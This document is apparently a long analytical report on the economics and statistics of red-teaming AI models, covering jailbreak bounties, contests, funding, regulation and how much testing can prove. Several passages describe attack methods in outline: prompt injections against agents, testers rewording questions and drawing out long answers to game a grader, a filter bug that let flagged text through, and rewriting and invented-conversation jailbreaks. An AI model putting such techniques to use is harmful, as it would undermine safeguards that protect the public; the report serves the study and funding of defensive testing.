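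Prompt injections worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. Gray Swan's next big contest covered only prompt injections. It opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios came out weekly until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A person had to direct any AI agent used in the contest, and Gray Swan would bar anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent.

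The prize pool was 75% larger than in 2025, for a contest about half as long. One reason to pay more is that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, testers broke some open models within minutes and the best-defended ones usually within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up attacks on agents takes much more technical skill. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, so part of its spending goes on training future testers.

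A contest's headcount can greatly overstate how many testers can get past strong defences. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a smaller, ten-day contest run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of participants solved the first task and 34% solved the last, so about 74 people, a seventh of those who registered, got past the hardest defences.

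### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

The best-documented bounty tested the first version of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filter system. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) gave testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered them all. Partial results earned less. Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applications, and about 183 of them were active. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

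Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each hour participants spent. At $200 an hour, the same time would have cost $944,000. Most participants presumably weren't experts who could charge that rate, and some will have taken part out of curiosity or for practice, but the bounty still bought far more hours than one would expect from its payouts.

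The contract shaped how the testers spent those hours. An automated grader awarded points for each expected detail in an answer, and counted a question as answered if the response scored at least half as much as an unprotected model's. The most successful testers mostly targeted the grader. Some reworded the questions until they sounded innocent, and others drew out very long answers that collected points through their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that grading was the weakest part of their system. One apparently universal jailbreak turned out to rely on a software error that let text through after the filter had flagged it, which was useful to learn but not what the bounty was for.

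The tested system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's report, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

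Anthropic's demonstration began without prizes. On the third day the company offered $10,000 for the first full pass and $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak, and the successes came three and four days later. The money may have attracted more skilled people or kept them trying, but participants had also had more time to learn. Anthropic then paid for the two passes that had won neither prize, bringing the total to $55,000, and paying more than it had promised makes its next offer more credible.

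| Exercise | Participants | Payout per participant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | $6 | 2,702 accepted submissions |
| Agent contest, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About $86 | Over 62,000 successes |
| Private classifier bounty | 183 active | $519 | No universal jailbreak |
| Public classifier demonstration | 339 | $162 | One universal jailbreak |

Participants were paid more where success was harder and rarer. The two classifier tests can't be compared fairly because they used different systems, questions and rules. Estimating how safe a system is from thousands of hours of testing without a successful attack is a separate statistical problem.

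### Jailbreak bounties and software bounties

AI companies pay software bounties for finding flaws in their websites, accounts and servers, and model bounties for making the model itself misbehave. In 2023 OpenAI excluded model behaviour from its software bounty because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. An engineer can patch a faulty login page and check that the patch works, but a jailbreak may work only some of the time and come back in another form after retraining.

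For model behaviour, the largest rewards are for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 (*Model safety bug bounty*) and up to $25,000 in May 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Its current terms, in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, offer up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Anthropic sets the payment on a sliding scale at its sole discretion. Accepted testers get free access to the model, which removes most of their token costs.

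OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) also offered $25,000, but for getting answers to five questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 in July 2026 and made the programme permanent, starting with GPT-5.6.

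Testers can earn more for finding software flaws. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to its *Security on the path to AGI*. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the November 2026 terms offer a base of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. The midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, which probably matters more to a working researcher than the maximum reward.

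A case from shortly before that increase shows why. Three researchers used Claude models to find and combine two flaws that gave them access to OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that they spent just under $3,000 on tokens and received $6,500. The remaining $3,500 or so would cover less than six hours each at $200 an hour. They could easily have lost money on a discovery that a hostile buyer would have valued far more highly.

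### What an unclaimed bounty shows

A bounty is a price offered for an attack. If someone claims it, finding the attack probably cost that person less than the reward. An unclaimed bounty indicates that finding an attack costs more than the reward only if enough able people looked for one and expected to be paid.

A tester who cares only about money will search for at most

chance of success × chance of being paid × reward ÷ hourly rate.

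For a $50,000 reward and a rate of $200 an hour, this gives:

| Chance of success | Chance of being paid | Hours worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 250 |
| 50% | 80% | 100 |
| 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 10% | 20% | 5 |

Ten testers in the third row would together do 200 hours of work, worth $40,000, before giving up, while one tester would do $4,000 worth. The $50,000 bounty would go unclaimed in both cases, so an outsider who saw only the reward couldn't tell how much searching had been done. If only the first finder gets paid, each rival also lowers the others' chance of collecting, so ten testers may do much less than ten times the work of one.

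Anthropic's counts of participants and hours are more informative than the size of its reward. OpenAI's notice that it raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 doesn't include the number of entrants, hours or claims. The increase might mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, that OpenAI has more to lose from them, or that too few good people applied at the lower amount.

A bounty can go unclaimed even when someone has a jailbreak. That person may be saving it for a stronger model, or may prefer to use it. A developer could learn more by raising the reward in steps until someone claims it, though testers who expect another increase might wait. Competition would limit this, since a tester who waits risks losing the reward to someone who reports first.

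### Criticisms of bounties

Anthropic's first classifier test aimed at a single universal jailbreak, one that answered all the questions, though it also paid for partial answers. Anthropic's reason for this focus is that a novice building a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the focus because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a gap, which is a fair comment on the headline result. A fraudster may need only one answer, so the same rule would be a poor choice for a bounty on fraud.

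*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises the narrow scope of existing bounties. OpenAI's general safety bounty mostly covers agents that cause material harm and excludes disallowed content, while Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks altogether. OpenAI also asks that a flaw work at least 50% of the time. The essay counts six rewards since OpenAI's programme began in July 2025, with a recent average of $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the essay, is that the systems are already fairly robust, but low awareness or stingy judging can't be ruled out because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects.

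The 50% rule looks hard to defend when attackers can retry. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. But the rule saves reviewers effort. They need only five tries to have a more than 95% chance of seeing a 50% attack work at least once, compared with 29 tries for a 10% attack. Now that a program can rerun a report cheaply, a lower threshold for serious harms seems affordable.

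Secrecy agreements draw criticism too. Anthropic's testers may reveal that they took part, but need permission to describe any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Testers therefore can't build a public reputation on their best work, which makes the job worth less to them, and outsiders can't check the company's account. The companies argue that publishing a working method would spare attackers the work of developing it. That justifies hiding the method, but hardly the number of entrants, the hours or the total payout. Feffer and colleagues similarly consider costs fairly safe to publish, but none of the six cases they studied reported them in full. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether they could afford to run such a test themselves.

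Both companies admit testers to their jailbreak bounties by application or invitation. Screening keeps out people who might misuse what they find, and saves reviewers' time. It also favours people with a track record. The lawyer who topped Gray Swan's first leaderboard might not have been admitted if applicants were selected for experience in AI red-teaming or biosecurity. The essay proposes a trial environment with no sensitive material, where newcomers could qualify by showing how they work.

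Open entry has become more expensive because AI models can write plausible reports in bulk. If a programme receives 100 reports, 10 of them valid, and each takes $50 of a reviewer's time, review costs $500 per valid report. If AI models add 900 worthless reports, that rises to $5,000. As with phishing emails, sending bad reports in bulk can be profitable even if few succeed, because each one costs the sender almost nothing.

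Sprague says HackerOne now gives priority to researchers whose earlier reports were valid, reproducible and new, and concedes that others wait longer. OpenAI pays a multiplier for high-quality reports, which can include a reliable demonstration of the flaw, so finders have a reason to do some of the checking. Neither measure removes the next bottleneck, which is repairing the flaws. HackerOne's customers cut the time to repair critical flaws by roughly 70% in a year, but the backlog grew because discovery sped up even more. Researchers still earned over $47 million through its platform in the first half of 2026, more than 25% up on a year earlier, though Sprague says easy findings now pay less. That figure covers software bounties of every kind, so it is weak evidence of demand for people who jailbreak models.

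### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues' criticism applies to more than bounties. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, but none led the developers to withhold the model. The developers proposed fixes instead, often without enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the fixes had worked. On this view, a company can pay for many hours of testing and publish the total without changing its plans.

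Their own evidence partly answers this, because in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A developer that fixes a flaw before release has got something for its money, even if it cancels nothing. The cases also date from 2023 or earlier. The published results of the classifier tests include hours, payouts and failures, even embarrassing ones involving the grader, which is much more than was disclosed in most of the six cases.

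But payment terms alone can't make a developer act on a bad result. Feffer and colleagues list questions to settle before, during and after a test, including how much risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources match a real adversary's, what the exercise cost, and who is responsible for the fix. The question about acceptable risk seems the most useful to a buyer. If a developer writes down beforehand which finding would delay the release, its testers know what to look for, and the developer will find it much harder to explain the finding away afterwards.

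## Who pays for testing and who is obliged to

When a developer delays a release because testing found a problem, it bears the cost of the delay, but many of the people it protects are not its customers. Suppose another round of tests would cost $100,000 and prevent $1 million of fraud. If only $50,000 of those losses would reach the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, running the tests would leave it $50,000 worse off, even though society as a whole would gain $900,000.

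An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Here the transaction is between the developer and a paying user who is a fraudster, and $950,000 of the harm falls on strangers.

By this argument, developers will test less than society would want, though they may still test a lot. Ofcom says a key incentive to red-team is proving to customers that a model is safe. That incentive is strongest when the customer is also the victim. A shop whose chatbot gives away vouchers loses money and can switch to another supplier, but someone hurt by a weapon that a model helped to build isn't the developer's customer. The shortfall in testing is therefore probably smallest for attacks on paying customers, which include many prompt injections, and largest for weapons and for fraud against people who aren't customers.

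Competition adds to the problem because a developer that spends an extra month on testing loses a month of sales, some of them to rivals that skipped the tests. If every developer had to wait, each would lose less. This may be one reason OpenAI supported compulsory third-party safety reviews in September 2026, a move reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A less flattering reason is that a large company can absorb the cost of a review more easily than a small rival.

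### Attack data and shared tests

Some products of testing are close to what economists call public goods. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop people who haven't paid from using it. A published collection of attacks roughly fits this description, since any number of developers can train their models on it.

The agent contest that Gray Swan and UK AISI ran in 2025 paid $171,800 in prizes. If the attacks it produced were worth $50,000 to each of ten developers, they would gain $500,000 together, but no developer would pay for the contest alone. If they split the prizes evenly, each would pay about $17,000 and still come out ahead. But a developer would gain even more by letting the other nine pay and then downloading the results.

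Attack data differs from the textbook public good in two ways. Attackers can download it too, and a shared test can lose its value as a measure if developers train on it, deliberately or not, because a good score may then show only that the model has seen the questions.

Test builders keep some tests secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. The questions have both harmless and dangerous uses, and the roughly 30 models tested usually answered even when they recognised the danger. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Secrecy keeps a test useful for longer, but other testers then have to pay for their own.

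Software and methods stay useful for longer. Since 2024 the UK institute has offered Inspect, a free platform with ready-made code for running evaluations, which doesn't become less useful as more people use it. NIST, the US standards agency, is consulting until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring how much AI helps someone attempting a harmful task. Public money seems best spent on tools like these, because everybody can use them but nobody has much reason to sell them.

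### Who pays now

Developers pay for most red-teaming, whether their own staff or hired outsiders do it. How much they pay is largely unknown. Ofcom found in 2024 that no firm disclosed the full cost of an exercise. Later accounts, such as Anthropic's reports on its classifier bounties, give payouts and hours but no red-teaming budget.

The limited figures Ofcom collected suggest that outside experts were once a small expense. OpenAI invited 50 of them to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour, for a total of $50,000 to $200,000. Ofcom also estimated that a fictional social media service would need 143 person-days to test a new chatbot for eating disorder content, including 50 for ten technologists to run the attacks. At $100 an hour and eight hours a day, that is about $114,000, excluding computing and repairs. Both examples involve models far weaker than today's.

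Governments and pooled funds publish more, although none of the totals below is a red-teaming budget.

| Funder | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m, then £60m a year | 2025/26, then to 2029/30 | All the institute's work |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | All the centre's work |
| European AI Office | €9.08m | One tender, with at least one three-year contract | Risk models, evaluations, red-teaming on demand |
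| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | Since late 2023 | Research grants |
| The Alignment Project | Over £27m | Total by February 2026 | Alignment research |

The British figures come from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025), which describes them as a guide. The AI Security Institute's funding is meant to "maintain current operations". With 3% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 8% less than in 2026/27, while the number and ability of the models to test will presumably grow. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body. The team finds flaws that companies can fix before a wide release, and it publishes general results.

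The American centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, roughly a seventh of the British budget, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount. *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation by Gates and Szakal, sets out a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million. The same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14%.

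The European Commission buys testing from contractors. Its tender was worth €9.08 million and had six lots, five for particular risks and one for testing software, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. If every contract ran for three years, that would be about €3 million a year. FAR.AI leads the three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which includes red-teaming, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group won the lot on risks to society, as it announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

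Philanthropic funding is harder to measure. The AI Safety Fund gets money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from donors including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, but its published total doesn't separate company money from charitable money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million. Only some of these projects, such as one on automated red-teaming for biosecurity, involve attacking models.

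The Alignment Project, which UK AISI created and OpenAI helps to fund, has raised more than the AI Safety Fund, according to Business Today (2026). But it funds research into making AI systems behave as intended, so counting its money as funding for testing would be misleading.

### When the tested company hires the tester

A developer that commissions an outside test usually chooses the tester, pays the bill and decides what the tester can see. This gives the tester a financial reason to soften its report, even if the developer never asks it to. Suppose a testing firm makes $50,000 profit on each contract and expects ten more from the same client. A harsh report that adds a 20% chance of losing that client costs the firm $100,000 in expected profit, twice what it earns from the current job.

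When a developer chooses its own tester, the choice can distort results even if every tester is honest, because some testing firms are stricter than others and the developer can learn which ones before it signs the next contract. Ofcom cites research by Longpre and colleagues, who found that researcher access programmes sometimes showed "favouritism towards researchers aligned with the company's values".

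Control over access may matter most. A tester who gets three days, an old version of the model and an account that the monitoring system keeps closing can truthfully report finding nothing, so readers of the report need to know how limited the access was.

The severity of the conflict depends on the purpose of the test. A developer that wants a private list of flaws to fix has good reason to hire the harshest tester it can find, but a developer that wants a public document to reassure customers or regulators gains from a lenient one. The two purposes call for different contracts, and combining them in one exercise probably makes the tester less candid.

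Funding in such a small field is also hard to untangle. FAR.AI has tested Anthropic's classifiers, received a grant from a fund that four developers helped to pay for, and now works for the European regulator. Its leaderboard still reported cheap jailbreaks for a model from Google, one of those four developers. Anthropic and OpenAI, also among the four, got the best results, but Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment likewise found a Claude model unusually hard to persuade. These results show no sign that funding influenced them. Still, readers can check this only because FAR.AI published its method and its unflattering findings, which a tester working under a secrecy agreement couldn't do.

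### What the rules require

The European Union has the firmest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run adversarial tests on them and document the testing. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, in which they agree to give evaluators adequate staff, computing power and time. The code sets no minimum budget, so a developer and a regulator can disagree in good faith about what is adequate.

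The regulator can also run its own tests. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, explains that the Act lets the AI Office evaluate models and lets the Commission ask a developer to "restrict the availability of the model". Contractors hired under the tender will build test tools that are "private to the Commission", so developers can't prepare for them. The budget averages about €1.5 million per lot, which is enough to check some of the developers' work but not to replace it.

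California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they use outside assessors. The law doesn't require them to hire assessors or spend a particular amount. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

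No federal law sets a testing budget, and the main federal arrangements are voluntary. NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes "voluntary agreements" with developers as the basis for its evaluations. Under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, the government asks participating developers to give it certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order concerns what models can do in cyberattacks, not whether their safeguards hold. The government finalised its testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

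Six companies also signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "nonbinding accord". In December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and reports that their deadlines for control standards fall in January. The companies will thus choose their own auditors before settling the standards that those auditors would presumably check.

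Voluntary rules can still have force. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But a company can't easily budget for an informal expectation, and an outsider can't check whether the company has met it.

### Proposed remedies

A pooled fund means that the company under test no longer pays the tester directly. But each developer would prefer the others to contribute, which is the same problem the fund is meant to solve. The AI Safety Fund is small, at $10 million over several years, and has become less independent. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, but the developers' own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money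 on narrow research projects, which won't necessarily provide a tester for a model that is about to be released.

A levy would make contributions compulsory. A 0.1% levy on a developer with $10 billion in revenue would raise $10 million, as much as Congress gave the American centre for a year. But a levy on revenue charges careful and careless developers the same rate, so it funds testing without rewarding safety. It would also miss anyone who releases a dangerous model for free. Legislators would have to pick a rate, and Obernolte's withdrawn amendment suggests they don't know what the money should buy.

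Of the three main bills before Congress, one, the draft SAFE AI Act, relies on government testers, who have no product to sell. It would place them inside AI companies, whereas the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would use independent verification organisations. None of the three was law in early December 2026, and most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

Governments have interests of their own, however. CAISSI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which is in tension with publishing unfavourable findings about American models. A tester that depends on voluntary access also has to stay on good terms with the developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the executive order the head of the National Security Agency both sets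 the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose agreements restrict outside work and so keep them from relying on developers' money. It concedes that this would add time and cost, though the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

The SAFE bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability addresses the externality by making developers pay for harm to others. In the opening example, a developer liable for the full $1 million of fraud would run the $100,000 test without being ordered to. But victims may struggle to prove which model was involved, a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and a user's deliberate fraud may not count as an unintended action by the model.

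Legal protection for independent researchers is the cheapest remedy. Ofcom reports that some developers prohibit outside red-teaming, so people who try it risk account bans or legal action. Bans also make honest research more expensive, because researchers without an exemption have to keep replacing closed accounts, as attackers do. A promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith would allow testing by people the developer didn't choose.

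One objection to this protection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Requiring people to register first would help, but an outside body would have to keep the register, because otherwise developers would be choosing their testers again. Protection also doesn't give testers money or access to unreleased models. Some tests would remain illegal whatever a developer promised. Under UK law, for example, a tester who gets a model to produce child sexual abuse material may be committing a crime, and only Parliament can change that.

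## What a given amount of testing can show

Whoever pays for a test usually gets a count of attempts and successes. Turning that count into a claim about risk requires arithmetic and assumptions, and the assumptions are less reliable than the arithmetic.

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get harmful help from a model, and every one fails. By the rule of three, the true success rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 10,000 successes in ten million similar attempts.

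A persistent attacker needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability p, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 0.1%, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The table shows both calculations for other numbers of attempts, with costs based on 2.2 cents per attempt, the price calculated earlier for a short exchange with Claude Fable 5.

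| Clean tests | Cost | Upper limit on success rate | Successes in ten million attempts | Chance that 1,000 tries succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $6.60 | 1% | Up to 100,000 | Up to 99.99% |
| 3,000 | $66 | 0.1% | Up to 10,000 | Up to 63% |
| 30,000 | $660 | 0.01% | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10% |
| 300,000 | $6,600 | 0.001% | Up to 100 | Up to 1% |
| 3,000,000 | $66,000 | 0.0001% | Up to 10 | Up to 0.1% |

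Lowering the limit tenfold multiplies the cost by ten. With ten-turn conversations at 49 cents each, the tests in the last row would cost about $1.5 million. The rule also applies to hours of testing. Testers spent 4,720 hours on Anthropic's first classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests a rate below one per 1,600 hours of similar effort.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test result should change a buyer's mind. If a model failed 1% of the time, it would almost never pass 3,000 tests without a failure, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. If it failed once in a million attempts, it would pass all 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence against that rate. Kaur finds a threshold failure rate between these two, which is inversely proportional to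 the number of tests. Above it, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Kaur also checked eight evaluation suites and found that current benchmarks were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that tries are independent and that the tests resemble real attacks.

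Tries aren't independent if success depends mostly on the request. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every request has a 0.1% chance on each try, or that one request in a thousand always works and the others never do. Someone who sends a single request a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and a 0.1% chance in the second. For the same reason, 3,000 tests that try 30 requests 100 times each reveal little about a 31st request.

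The assumption that tests resemble attacks can be much further off. In experiments by He and colleagues, an automated attack called Rainbow Teaming made 100 calls for each of 200 harmful requests to one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. None of the 20,000 calls succeeded, which by the rule of three would put Rainbow Teaming's success rate below 0.015%. But this was very poor evidence of how well the model would resist other attacks. ReNeLLM, the rewriting attack described earlier, succeeded on 97% of the same requests to the same model, with an average of 7.1 calls.

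Adaptive attackers learn from each refusal, so their chance of success can rise from one try to the next, while the formula holds it constant. They can also deliberately look for weaknesses in areas the testers left out.

Adaptive testing narrows this gap, but Kaur shows that its results are informative only to the extent that a red team performs differently on dangerous and acceptable models. A team with a high success rate can still provide little evidence. Suppose it breaks 95% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. When it breaks a model, the odds that the model is dangerous rise by only 6%. If a team instead breaks 60% of dangerous models and 2% of acceptable ones, each success multiplies those odds by 30.

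### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots what testers have found against what they have spent. It usually rises steeply and then flattens as the easy finds run out, so each further find costs more. Testers often take the flat part as a sign to stop.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for AI agents. Its automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 versions of 44 harmful tasks, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first success. The paper uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, but replaces time with the number of strategies tried before the first jailbreak. A task that withstands all ten strategies counts as unbroken so far rather than safe.

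They also reduce each curve to one number, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery:

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10),

where D(s) is the share of tasks broken within s strategies. Suppose two models both end with 60% of tasks broken. If the first strategy did all the damage on one model, its RMJD is 6. If nothing worked on the other until the tenth strategy, its RMJD is 0.6.

Cutting the budget from ten strategies to five reduced the harmful work the agents completed by an average of 9.4%. The drop was about 7% for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 13% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two that completed the least. A short test therefore underestimates how much harmful work a model will complete, and does so slightly more for well-defended models than for weak ones.

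Survival analysis also gives the hazard, the chance that the next strategy works after all the earlier ones have failed. The hazard for Gemini 3 Flash was 1.18 to 2.08 times as high in Urdu as in English (95% confidence interval), while the hazard for Qwen3-Next was 0.44 to 0.74 times as high in Telugu as in English. Talokar and colleagues found no general tendency for less common languages to make agents easier to break, so a tester can't correct an English-only result with a standard multiplier.

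*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) allowed many more attempts, up to 100 at each of 50 harmful requests. The attacker model invented conversations leading up to each request, and used the scores of earlier attempts to write better ones. The judge scored attempts on the 0 to 5 scale from Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, on which a 4 means nearly complete instructions.

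| Target | Score of 4 or 5 within 10, 50 and 100 attempts | Score of 5 within 10, 50 and 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 62%, 88%, 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96%, 100%, 100% | 36%, 68%, 90% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 76%, 96%, 100% | 48%, 78%, 90% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 40%, 74%, 90% | 28%, 46%, 72% |

At the lower standard, 10 attempts were enough for the two weakest models. At the top score, the first 10 attempts against gpt-oss 120B succeeded on 14 requests, the next 40 on 9 more, and the last 50 on another 13. These figures, from Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, seem to contradict their conclusion that attempts beyond 50 bring limited benefit.

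The search stopped working on a request once it got a top score, so the later attempts were spread over fewer requests. Allowing for this, each newly broken request took 26 to 36 attempts in the first stage, 120 to 160 in the second and 54 to 104 in the third. A tester who stopped at 50 attempts per request because returns were falling would have missed the improvement in the third stage. With just 50 requests, that improvement could be chance, or the attacker may have needed that long to learn what works on this model.

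A curve can also go flat because the testers have run out of ideas. CodeAttack, one of the methods that He and colleagues tested, has eight fixed templates, so its curve can't rise after the eighth call, however many weaknesses remain. A tester should at least try a different kind of attack before treating a flat curve as a reason to stop.

### Forecasting rare failures

A popular model may answer billions of queries a day, far more than even a long test can include. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict failures at that scale from a smaller test by measuring how close each test query comes to causing a failure.

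A query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 repetitions. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They look at the worst queries in a sample and ask how much worse the worst would be in a larger sample. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they find that roughly

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−d),

where C and d are constants for a given model and behaviour. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line. They fit it to the ten worst queries in the test and extend it.

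Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The left side of the formula has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 100,000 has a 1.7% chance, and the worst in a million has a 6.5% chance. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

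Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they tended to overstate the risk. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries, were too low 72% of the time.

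The forecasts can also help a tester choose which attacker model to pay for. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap attacker model with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Their forecasts picked the better purchase 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the worst queries found by the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

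The method adds to the cost of testing because measuring small probabilities takes many samples. In their most realistic test, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each query. At 2.2 cents an answer, drawing 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries would cost $2,200, compared with $22 for one answer to each.

A developer can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare failure rate by using importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating an unsafe version of the model, sampling harmful answers from it, and correcting for how much rarer they are in the original. If an answer has a 20% chance in the unsafe version and a 0.002% chance in the original, each appearance counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure. The tester sees plenty of failures and can still estimate a very low rate. Outside testers without access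 to the model's internals would find this hard to do.

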